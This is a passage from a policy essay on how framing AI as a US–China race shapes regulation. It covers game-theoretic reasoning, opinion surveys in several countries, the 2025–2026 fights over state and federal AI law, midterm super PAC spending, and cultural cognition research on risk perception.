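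The race frame also lowers trust. A government that interprets every Chinese data centre as a bid for supremacy will put q close to zero, and so will race even if it is very frightened of AI.

The race frame also makes restraint look like defeat. Vice President JD Vance worried that if America paused, we could "find ourselves all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", which the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) quote in *The AI Race Isn't Real*. A government that expects this will consider holding back alone far worse than gaining nothing. If the value of holding back alone falls from 0 to −10 and p is 10 percent, the government has to be 74 percent sure that its rival will hold back before it does so too, up from 44 percent.

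People can accept the race frame and still believe that AI is dangerous. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has said that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". Persuading such officials that AI is somewhat riskier than they thought might not change their decision, because the race frame has raised the level of risk at which they would stop.

The frame can create the race it describes. When one country invests more because it thinks its rival is racing, the rival sees the investment as a threat and invests more too. Arbel and Tokson call this a security dilemma, in which each side's defensive steps leave both less secure. A 2026 essay collection from the Bennett School of Public Policy at Cambridge likewise warns that the race frame is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can become self-fulfilling.

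### Is China racing?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, has criticised race rhetoric since at least 2018. In *An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018), he and Cave warned that both the rhetoric and any real race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely.

In a later essay for The Wire China, he and the researcher Kristy Loke argued that China does not appear to be racing to AGI. Most of its influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent. Its leaders had not made AGI a national target, and wanted companies to adopt AI so that the economy would depend less on cheap exports. There was no sign of a huge state project to build AGI, and the government had proposed a system for overseeing AI security. He and Loke thought the real race was between American companies, which used the possibility of Chinese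 AGI to argue against regulation at home.

Sam Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that it was a sales pitch. In 2024, opponents of a California bill that would have required safety testing warned that it would let China take the lead. Transformer, which reports both episodes, also reports that a Chinese participant at a 2025 conference in Shanghai said the US AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for "global dominance", made it very hard for those in China who wanted safety guardrails. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a paper on race rhetoric in both countries, calls the result "Regulation Sacrifice".

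Arbel and Tokson think the benefit of winning is exaggerated because AI competition, unlike the space race, has no finish line, and knowledge spreads quickly. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024 without explaining how it worked, yet the Chinese company DeepSeek had a similar one four months later. If a lead is that brief, being the only country to race might be worth 6 in the invented game instead of 10, and holding back could be worthwhile at any risk above 1 percent.

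However, their argument is weaker if AI speeds up AI research, because a small lead could then grow. They reply that returns will probably diminish and that electricity and hardware will become the bottlenecks. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think the early stages of this speed-up may already be visible in the way developers use coding agents.

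There is also plenty of evidence of real competition. China announced in 2017 that it wanted to be a world leader in AI by 2030. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive announced a plan for superintelligence with more than $53 billion in investment. In its latest five-year plan, from March 2026, China said in cautious terms that it would explore ways to develop general AI. Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy its models' abilities. According to Transcend's *Beware the hubris of an AI narrative*, advanced chips also reach China through Southeast Asia despite American restrictions.

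Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke accept that rivalry is inevitable for now. Their better-supported claim is that the Chinese state has not organised itself to reach AGI first. That could change, and Rendall and colleagues say only that China does not "yet" appear bent on racing to superintelligence. They think a race would endanger even the country that expected to win, because its rival might overtake it, the tension might cause a war, or the resulting AI might be impossible to control.

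Some experts disagree that racing is destabilising. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that faster AGI development could make relations between the powers more stable. For example, AGI might help governments monitor an arms agreement or avoid misjudging each other. But those benefits depend on people being able to control AGI.

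### Checking instead of trusting

If the rivalry is real, an agreement can't depend on goodwill. Scher and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted one for countries that distrust each other. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training with more than 10²⁴ operations would be illegal, and anything between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. The upper limit is strict, at about a quarter of the operations used to train DeepSeek's R1, which was released in January 2025.

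The coalition could check these limits because advanced training needs thousands of specialised chips, which few companies make. It would find existing chips, track new ones and let inspectors visit the sites that house them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

Better algorithms let developers get more from the same number of operations, so the draft agreement also restricts some research. Algorithms are harder to police than chips, which inspectors can count, so the draft relies on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce these restrictions. Scher and colleagues think the agreement would work technically if governments adopted it today, but acknowledge that the political will doesn't exist.

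### Does the race frame work on voters?

In an early experiment, Zhang and Dafoe tested arguments about an arms race on 2,000 Americans. GovAI, then a research programme at Oxford, described the experiment in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. Everyone first read that an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. A control group read nothing more. The others read one of three short news articles, in which a security official urged America to stay ahead, Elon Musk warned that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war, or Stephen Hawking gave a similar warning and appealed to the common good of humanity.

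Participants then judged two statements: that the United States should invest more in military AI even if this made the arms race worse, and that it should work hard to cooperate with China even if this meant giving up some advantages. People weakly agreed with both, and their answers were almost uncorrelated (r = −0.05), so most people evidently saw no need to choose between them.

Only Musk's warning had a clear effect. It reduced agreement with military investment, by 27 percent according to GovAI, but did not significantly increase support for cooperation. The call to stay ahead of China changed neither answer. Even the control group had read that a race was under way, so the experiment tested the effect of adding an argument to the race frame, not the effect of the frame itself. It also took place years before ChatGPT. Hawking's very similar warning had little effect, so Musk's may have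 worked partly because it came from him, or the result may be partly due to chance.

More recent polls ask people to weigh the race against safety. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* found that in April 2026 most American voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead as a result. Jones (2026) reports a similar result from a poll for a coalition of creative organisations in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*. Safety was also more popular than speed in a 2024 AI Policy Institute poll reported by TIME, in which 50 percent of voters wanted America to use its lead to impose safety restrictions on every country, while 23 percent wanted it to build powerful AI as fast as possible.

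None of these polls randomly assigned people to hear the race frame, so they can't show how much it changes opinion. They suggest that people who also hear about safety don't necessarily favor the race argument. But in ordinary politics many people will hear only one side, such as the advertisements' claim that America couldn't let China "get the upper hand".

Americans value U.S. leadership in AI. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports that people more familiar with AI considered it more important. In June 2026, 43 percent of Americans told Pew Research Center that it was extremely or very important, while 22 percent said it was not too or not at all important. Republicans rated it as more important than Democrats did. People can want the United States to lead and still want limits on AI, as long as the limits also apply to China.

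Many Americans may also misjudge who is ahead. In 2018, Americans rated US and Chinese AI research about equally. In the 2026 Pew survey, three times as many said China was more advanced as said the United States was, though many weren't sure. In the moratorium model, the country that is behind is the one tempted to race while its rival pauses. American voters who think their country is behind may find a pause harder to accept than they would if they knew it was ahead.

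### What people in seven countries want

Lundgren and Tallberg asked people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States to choose between proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or warfare. Each participant saw nine pairs. A proposal aimed either to protect people's safety or to promote innovation, came from governments or technology firms, and applied nationally or internationally. The researchers varied these features at random, a method called a conjoint experiment.

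Safety mattered most when people chose between proposals. They chose proposals that put safety first about 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. This gap understates the preference, because both proposals had the same aim in about 43 percent of pairs. When the aims differed, people must have chosen safety about 60 percent of the time. The preference for international over national rules was much weaker, since people would have chosen international rules roughly 53 percent of the time when the proposals differed on this.

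Brazilians, Germans, Indians, South Africans and Britons preferred international rules, but respondents in the two countries whose agreement matters most did not. Americans had no clear preference, and Chinese respondents preferred national rules. Americans strongly favoured safety over innovation. Chinese respondents leaned the same way, but the result was not statistically significant.

These results cast doubt on the idea that public worry will lead countries to agree on joint limits. People who saw AI as riskier had a stronger preference for safety, but the strongest preference for international rules was among people who already believed in working with other countries, even if it meant giving up some national sovereignty. A worried American may want strict American rules rather than international ones. Wealthy, well-educated people in professional or managerial jobs also gave less priority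 to safety than others, and they are more likely to have influence over negotiations.

However, even the less popular options scored above the midpoint when people rated them separately, so Chinese and American respondents were not rejecting international rules outright. Across the seven countries, the preference for such rules was stronger for warfare, where one country's AI most obviously endangers another, than for policing or the workplace. The experiment did not include loss of control, which also endangers other countries. It also did not tell people that a rival would have to obey the same rule, which is the main attraction of a joint limit.

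### Optimism, worry and support for limits

In China, optimism about AI appears to coexist with support for limits on it. Support for regulation in the seven-country study was highest in China, Britain and the United States. A survey of students at elite Chinese universities, published by the Jamestown Foundation, found great optimism about AI, yet 31 percent said the government should regulate it and only 6 percent said it should not. In other countries, by contrast, optimists tend to want less regulation.

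More than 60 percent of the students were on neither side, so those figures don't show overwhelming demand for rules. The students also ranked AI that doesn't share human aims as the least likely of several possible causes of human extinction, below nuclear war, climate change and pandemics. Someone with these views could support rules on deepfakes or privacy but see no reason for a joint pause, and would put p close to zero in the invented game. Optimism may therefore be less of an obstacle to Chinese regulation than to an agreement on superintelligence, although Chinese leaders don't face competitive elections and may see the danger differently from students.

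Trust is low on the American side. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's spring survey, only 5 percent of Americans expected AI to improve relations with China, the survey's most pessimistic result, according to ScienceBlog.

Worry about AI doesn't always make people want restraint. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and the United States, about six military uses of AI. People who saw AI as risky were more supportive of these uses, although the researchers had expected them to be less supportive. The strongest predictor of support was believing that AI is beneficial, followed by hawkish views on foreign policy. Weapons that kill without human control were the least popular use in every country.

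Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some people may see military AI as a necessary response to a dangerous technology. The invented game predicts that anyone who fears AI but expects the rival to race will take the same view. A correlation can't confirm this explanation. Europeans who distrusted Russia were more supportive of military AI, as it predicts, but so were Britons and Americans who trusted the United States.

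## How opinion and framing reach law

A public wish for limits on AI can become law in several ways. Voters can replace politicians who ignore them, and politicians who fear this may act early. An issue can become so prominent that lawmakers no longer dare to leave it to companies. Organised groups, such as bereaved parents or state attorneys general, can press a demand that most people share but seldom think about. Officials can also adopt a frame and write it into policy without public pressure.

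If AI law depends mainly on elections and how much attention the issue gets, a more worried public should make joint limits more likely. If it depends more on how officials themselves frame AI, campaigners might achieve more by persuading one governor than by persuading a large number of voters.

### How much average citizens count

The best-known evidence that voters hardly matter comes from the political scientist Martin Gilens. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, sets out Gilens's method before challenging it. Gilens collected polls on 1,779 possible policy changes from 1981 to 2002, estimated support for each among poor, middle-income and affluent Americans, and checked whether it became law within four years. The measure of responsiveness is β in this equation:

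policy = α + (β × support) + error

β measures how strongly the chance of adoption rises with a group's support. Gilens first found a positive β for every group, with 0.31 for the poor and 0.49 for the affluent. But middle-income and affluent people gave such similar answers (a correlation of 0.94) that he couldn't tell which group lawmakers were following, so he kept only the policies on which two groups differed by more than 10 points. On those, policy followed the preferences of the affluent and was almost unrelated to what other people wanted.

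In 2014 Gilens and Benjamin Page concluded that average citizens have "little or no independent influence". In their view, these citizens often get the policies they want, but only because richer people or organised interests want the same thing.

Enns argues that looking only at disagreements produced the result. An invented example with four policies shows how that could happen:

| Policy | Support among the affluent | Support among the poor | Chance of adoption |
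|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| B | 70% | 50% | 40% |
| C | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| D | 50% | 70% | 30% |

In an example with four policies, the affluent support A and B more than the poor do, and the poor support C and D more than the affluent do. Within each pair, the policy with 20 points more support among the poor is 10 points more likely to be adopted. Across all four policies, support among the poor no longer predicts adoption, but support among the affluent still does. This pattern, called Simpson's paradox, arises in Gilens's data partly because policies that the affluent prefer are adopted more often on average.

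However, the four invented policies are also consistent with lawmakers listening only to the affluent, because the chance of adoption rises with affluent support across all four. Enns accepts that Gilens's data can't show whether lawmakers respond more to one income group than to another. He finds that policy does follow the preferences of the public as a whole, even after accounting for the positions of business and other interest groups.

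*Testing Inferences about American Politics* (Bashir, 2015) questioned whether Gilens and Page could infer causation from the opinions of groups that mostly agree. The dispute also leaves out very rich donors and corporate lobbyists, who have the most at stake in AI policy. Gilens's "affluent" are people at the 90th income percentile, which in 2022 meant a family income of about $155,000, or roughly two teachers' salaries in Bakersfield, California. Washington Monthly's *To influence policy you have to be more than rich* (2016) attributes greater influence to those donors and lobbyists, whom polls can't measure.

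### Quiet issues and noisy ones

Corporate influence also depends on public attention. *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (Culpepper, 2011), a study of the rules on corporate takeovers in several rich countries, traces managers' influence to their lobbying capacity and the deference of legislators, not to campaign donations. Legislators defer because the subject is technical and few voters follow it. Culpepper's main finding, given in the chapter *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, is that the more the public cares about an issue, the less business can dominate the rules on it.

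American Affairs describes a study by Mark Smith of more than two thousand issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce took a position. The Chamber is one of the country's biggest spenders on lobbying, but it tended to lose unless public opinion was on its side.

Framing may therefore affect law by changing an issue's salience. The introduction to a later set of studies, *Quiet Politics and the Power of Business*, argues that people construct salience, so it isn't a fixed property of a subject. A campaigner who turns a clause about federal pre-emption (federal law overriding state law) into a story about children may weaken the companies' position before anyone changes their mind about AI. But laws to limit loss of control over AI depend on details such as computing thresholds and the scope of audits. Voters may force a legislature to act and then stop watching while lobbyists negotiate those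 details.

### The 99 to 1 vote

In May 2025, Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, floated a ban on state AI rules at a hearing, and Republicans put a ten-year ban into President Trump's tax and spending bill. Supporters said that a patchwork of state laws would slow companies down and help China. The ban was the top priority for Microsoft, Meta and other large technology companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025).

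Opponents campaigned loudly against the proposed ban on state AI regulation, mostly without mentioning loss of control over AI. Brown and O'Brien (2025), in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, describe a campaign about children, artists and states' rights. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who blames a chatbot for her 14-year-old son's suicide, wrote that the ban would let companies market dangerous products "with impunity". Most Republican governors signed a letter against it. Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now* reports that 40 state attorneys general and legislators from all 50 states also opposed it.

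Cruz then negotiated a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee. It cut the ban to five years and exempted laws protecting children, along with a Tennessee law against using AI to copy a musician's voice. Blackburn withdrew from the deal within a day and joined a Democrat, Maria Cantwell, in proposing to delete the whole provision. She said in a statement that the new wording could still let large companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives" (quoted in Hendrix, 2025, *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*).

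The 99 to 1 result makes the Senate look more united than it was. Cruz said the compromise would have "passed easily" if Blackburn had stayed with it. The head of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that opposed the ban, also thought it had seemed likely to survive hours earlier. Once the deal collapsed, its supporters had little reason to defend a losing provision, and Cruz voted to remove it.

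The link between framing and law is unusually well documented here, at least for Senator Blackburn. Negotiators rewrote the bill to answer complaints about children and musicians, and she publicly explained why the changes were not enough. The influence of voters is an inference. Eichen and colleagues point out that the vote agreed with majority opinion, but they don't claim to know what motivated senators. Governors and attorneys general were also defending their own powers, which they would have wanted to keep regardless of public opinion.

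The exemptions show a weakness in campaigning on harms other than loss of control. If the compromise had passed, child safety laws would have had some protection, but a state law about losing control of advanced AI would have had none.

### How the state laws passed

California's first attempt at a law on advanced AI, State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, relied openly on fear of catastrophe. It aimed to reduce the risk of catastrophic harm from models more powerful than any that then existed. Both chambers passed it in August 2024, by 48 to 16 and 30 to 9, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice, and their 2025 report emphasised transparency. In September 2025 he signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

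The governor's objections and the experts' advice explain the second bill's success better than a surge of public fear does, since national concern about AI was almost the same in both years in Pew's surveys. Public worry may still have given Wiener a reason to try again.

Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, whose name framed it as a safety measure. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it to resemble California's law more closely.

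Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Audits extend the transparency frame by letting an outsider check whether a company is following its published plan. The timing is equally consistent with growing public anger about AI and with legislators building on other states' laws.

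In Utah, White House opposition stopped an AI bill sponsored by a Republican. State representative Doug Fiefia's bill would have required published safety plans, incident reports, whistleblower protection and child protection plans for popular chatbots. A House committee approved it without dissent. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to an "unfixable bill", and the bill died in the Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Fiefia later beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary, by 69.5 to 30.5 percent. Opposing the White House on AI evidently didn't ruin his chances with voters, though the result doesn't show that they were rewarding him for the bill.

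Fiefia's bill applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold that SB 1047 had also used. The number passed from one group of drafters to another without any demand from ordinary voters, and much of the technical content of AI law probably spreads this way.

### Washington's later attempts

After the Senate vote, the Trump administration turned to measures that didn't need Congress, while some House members tried a narrower bill:

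| Date | Attempt | Effect on state AI laws |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Executive order | A Justice Department task force challenges them, and states with "onerous" laws lose some broadband money |
| June 2026 | House discussion draft | A three-year freeze |
| July 2026 | Federal Trade Commission's proposed statement | Laws give way where they conflict with federal regulation |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act, a House bill | States could not add duties for developers on risk transparency, audits or incident reports |
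| November 2026 | Proposed rewrite of the FRONTIER Act | Only laws weaker than the federal one give way |

The less public route had some success. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, and the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI sued over it. In May 2026 the state replaced it with a milder law before any court had ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The lawsuits may have caused the change, but the order of events doesn't prove it.

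The industry framed the issue mainly as one of cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimated that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of this was extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, so nearly all the saving depends on the group's assumptions about growth. The same argument failed in Connecticut, where the governor signed a broad AI law despite the group's warning of a "fragmented regulatory environment", as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports.

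The FRONTIER Act's sponsors framed the bill in several ways. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who introduced it and wrote it with Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, said it would protect Americans from "catastrophic risk", give developers clear rules and keep the United States ahead in AI, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The July version let states protect minors but barred them from imposing new duties in the areas that matter most for loss of control.

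Appeals to states' rights may not protect those duties well either. PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reports that in November the National Governors Association asked Congress to leave states their authority over how people use AI, but said the federal government should oversee national and international risks. Fiefia takes a similar view of catastrophic risks. The coalition that saved state laws in 2025 might therefore accept federal control of policy on these risks, even if the federal rules were weak.

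### One risk, several remedies

In autumn 2026 politicians and executives reacted to the same warnings with very different proposals. In his essay of 12 September, "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei used a safety frame, asking companies to slow down, admit outside evaluators and seek verifiable agreements with China. He also borrowed from the race frame. He wanted tighter controls on chip exports so that American companies could slow down without losing their lead, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles*.

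The next day, Trump used the race frame to reject the slowdown, saying "Whoever wins AI, wins." Sacks treated the danger as a matter of legal liability, arguing that a company whose product enabled a damaging cyberattack could face enormous claims and so had every reason to slow down on its own. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* describes these exchanges. It also describes how the same administration had acted much more forcefully in June, when it banned two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks because it feared that users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards.

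The White House used export control law for the ban because no law specific to AI safety existed. Framing the risk as a security issue therefore led to a stronger remedy than framing it as a safety issue, partly because officials already had security powers they could use. This makes Trump's argument in September that existing powers were enough easier to understand, although export controls were not designed to stop a company from losing control of a model inside its own buildings.

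Mint's *Trump dismisses concerns over growing AI risks, rejects call to slow development* reports that Senator Ted Cruz discussed a law on AI's "catastrophic risks" a year after trying to stop states from writing their own. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, went furthest with their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) reports that the bill would outlaw superintelligent systems and other systems with "precursor" traits listed in the bill, pause advanced development and create a federal AI department. A year earlier, when Sanders was framing AI mainly as a threat to jobs, his proposals included a 32-hour working week and a tax on companies that replace workers with machines, neither of which would make an AI system easier to stop.

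On 30 November, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, framed an international proposal on AI around human control. The UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, incident disclosure and independent checks. Few governments would object to humans staying in control, which makes the frame useful for diplomacy, but it does not specify what they would have to give up. China's foreign ministry had criticised "fearmongering" about AI in September, according to NDTV Profit's *'Traitors, Beware'*, so China may be more likely to accept a proposal about oversight than one about a slowdown.

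Britain offered a smaller example of reframing in February 2025, when the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. Ministers made the change without a public campaign for it. The institute continued its research on loss of control, and that July it announced a £15 million fund for alignment research. The narrower list of harms therefore still included the most extreme ones. It is hard to attribute the narrower focus to the word "security", because ministers announced the name and the priorities together.

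### Political money and the midterms

AI companies or their backers funded both sides of a fight over AI rules in the 2026 midterms. The money went through two networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, whose donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light federal regulation. Public First wants stricter rules, and Anthropic gave half of the $80 million that the group's super PAC had raised, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

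NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First spent more than $63 million, and that 10 of its 17 congressional candidates won. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 won, with two races not yet called. Those success rates, 59 and 85 percent, are weak evidence of influence, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats.

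The most expensive fight was over Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor, who ran for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him, and he lost the June primary. His defeat may frighten other legislators, even though his side spent more. The fight also hurt the winning side, because many OpenAI employees objected and Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million.

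After the primaries, the AI networks became much more cautious. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites an Intercept analysis which found that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. This roughly fits Culpepper's theory, since industry money should be safer to use where fewer voters are paying attention. Funding a candidate also did not guarantee their support. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, but he ended up favouring state AI rules that its funders opposed.

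Democrats won both chambers, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters said in an NBC exit poll that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. But the question did not have voters rank AI against other issues, and it combined AI with data centres.

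Several winning Democrats campaigned against data centres or technology billionaires, including Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa in Texas. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) also describes national conditions that strongly disadvantaged Republicans, so many of these candidates might have won without mentioning AI. To tell whether campaigning on AI helped, researchers would have to compare Democrats who did so with similar Democrats who did not.

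The election has already affected the drafting of law. On 19 November Trahan proposed that the FRONTIER Act override only weaker state laws. She is also adding disclosure and audit requirements for AI that helps build new AI, and may go ahead without Obernolte. She is freer to do so because her party will control the House, whether or not AI was the reason it won.

Passing such a bill is harder than rewriting it. If Democrats vote together, they need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most Senate bills require. To override a Trump veto with every member voting, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Either Republican voters would have to worry enough about AI to make dozens of their party's legislators defy the president, or Trump would have to decide that a limit no longer means losing to China.

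## Technologies whose risks divided the public

If Republican voters come to see worry about AI as a Democratic cause, Republican legislators will have little reason to defy a president over it. Something similar happened with climate change, but not with genetically modified food, even though many Americans distrust such food. Comparing these cases can suggest what makes a risk divide people by party, but there are few cases, and they differ in many ways.

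### Why people with different values fear different things

Cultural cognition is the theory that people judge risks in ways that fit the values of their group. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and his collaborators measure those values on two scales, which *Affect, Values, and Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* explains. The first runs from hierarchy to egalitarianism. Hierarchs prefer a society that distributes opportunities and duties according to fixed differences such as gender, race and class, while egalitarians want it to ignore those differences. The second runs from individualism to communitarianism. Individualists want people to look after themselves without interference, while communitarians want society to meet everyone's basic needs, even if individual interests have to give way.

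The theory predicts that hierarchs and individualists will play down the dangers of industry and technology. Individualists value free markets, and admitting that a factory is dangerous would justify restricting it. Hierarchs hear warnings about industry as attacks on the people who run businesses and governments. Egalitarians and communitarians take the same warnings seriously because they already associate industry with inequality and selfishness. Hierarchs and individualists have fears of their own, such as the damage that regulation might do to markets, so the theory doesn't imply that some people are more timid than others.

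Kahan also argues that people can disagree more as they learn more. One person's opinion about climate change has almost no effect on the climate, but that person can lose friends by holding an opinion their group rejects. People therefore have more to gain from agreeing with their group than from being right, and those who reason well are better at finding arguments for what their group believes. Kahan and Landrum (2017) conclude in *A Tale of Two Vaccines* that on divisive issues, the people who understand science best are likely to disagree the most.

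A simpler explanation is that well-informed people may hear more from their party's leaders. In *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, Tesler (2017) found that exposure to news was perhaps the strongest predictor of conservatives' doubts about climate change, but had no influence on their doubts about evolution. On this account, knowledge widens a divide only when it comes with exposure to political news, and a change in what leaders say could narrow the divide again.

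### Nanotechnology: an experiment with balanced information

In December 2006 Berkeley, California, became the first American government body to regulate nanotechnology, which makes materials and devices at the scale of atoms and molecules. The city's hazardous waste director had never heard of nanotechnology until a university proposed to build a laboratory there. That same month, Kahan's team ran an experiment on how ordinary Americans would react to this unfamiliar technology. *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (Braman, Kahan and colleagues, 2008) describes the experiment in detail, and *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009) is the journal version.

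Earlier polls had suggested that people would come to like nanotechnology as they learned about it. In this study too, 81 percent of those who already knew something about it thought its benefits would outweigh its risks, compared with 47 percent of those who knew little or nothing. But the people who knew something about it were also less worried about guns, mad cow disease and the internet. Learning about nanotechnology can't have caused that, so a general outlook probably explains both their interest in the technology and their lower concern about risks.

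To find out what information does by itself, the researchers divided about 1,850 people from an online panel into two groups. Around 1,500 read only a short definition. The other 350 or so also read a paragraph on possible benefits, such as stronger materials and better treatments for disease, and a paragraph on possible risks, such as harm from breathing in particles. Everyone then weighed the risks against the benefits on a four-point scale, on which a higher score is more favourable:

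| Group | Definition only | Balanced information | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 | −0.01 |
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 | +0.16 |
| Egalitarian individualists | 2.56 | 2.60 | +0.04 |
| Hierarchical communitarians | 2.63 | 2.47 | −0.16 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 | −0.16 |
| Republicans | 2.66 | 2.74 | +0.08 |
| Democrats | 2.66 | 2.62 | −0.04 |

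The information did not change how favourable people were on average, but it widened the gap between people with opposite values. Hierarchical individualists were 0.08 points less favourable than egalitarian communitarians among those who read only the definition, but 0.24 points more favourable among those who read both paragraphs.

These results offer modest support for the theory. The informed group had fewer than 90 people, on average, for each of the four combinations of values. The researchers also used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction and so make it easier to reach significance. Even with these tests, the split between hierarchs and egalitarians did not reach the usual 5 percent threshold. Hierarchical communitarians moved as far towards seeing risk as egalitarian communitarians did, so the scale from individualism to communitarianism seems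 to account for most of the divergence. Republicans and Democrats did not move apart significantly.

A later experiment on carbon nanotubes, one product of nanotechnology, had a different result. As Pate, He and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, scientific information raised support for the technology and politicised information lowered it, while warnings and corrections helped to reverse the drop. The experiment did not directly repeat Kahan's, because its participants did not read the same balanced pair of paragraphs. But it suggests that information can move the public as a whole, and that people have more trouble with information once it is politicised.

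Attitudes to AI may also reflect how people see risk in general. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026), an analysis of a Pew survey of 5,255 Americans, sorted people into four groups by their views of AI and found that the groups most concerned about AI also saw road hazards as more serious. The paper interprets this as evidence that worldviews shape both judgements, but the same pattern would appear if some people worried more about everything, whatever their values.

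As with nanotechnology, most people formed an opinion of AI before they knew much about it. However, when O'Shaughnessy and colleagues surveyed Americans in 2021, they did not find the division by values that the theory predicts. Individualists were more favourable to AI, as expected, but so were egalitarians, who tend to be wary of new technologies. The researchers suggest that egalitarians may have hoped automated decisions would weaken unfair hierarchies. They also note that Kahan's scales leave out some outlooks, such as fatalism, which could matter a great deal for a danger that many people think they can't influence. Liberal Democrats have since become much more concerned about AI, so opinion may now divide more as the theory predicts.

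### Two vaccines against cancer

Hepatitis B and human papillomavirus (HPV) are both sexually transmitted viruses that can cause cancer, and both have vaccines. American states began requiring the hepatitis B vaccine for school with almost no dispute, but the HPV vaccine caused a national controversy. Kahan thinks the difference lies in how each vaccine reached the public.

The hepatitis B vaccine followed the usual process. In the 1990s, the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended it for boys and girls. State health boards then added it to their vaccine lists, using powers that legislatures had given them long before. Campaigners therefore had no legislative votes to fight over, and most parents heard about the vaccine from their child's doctor.

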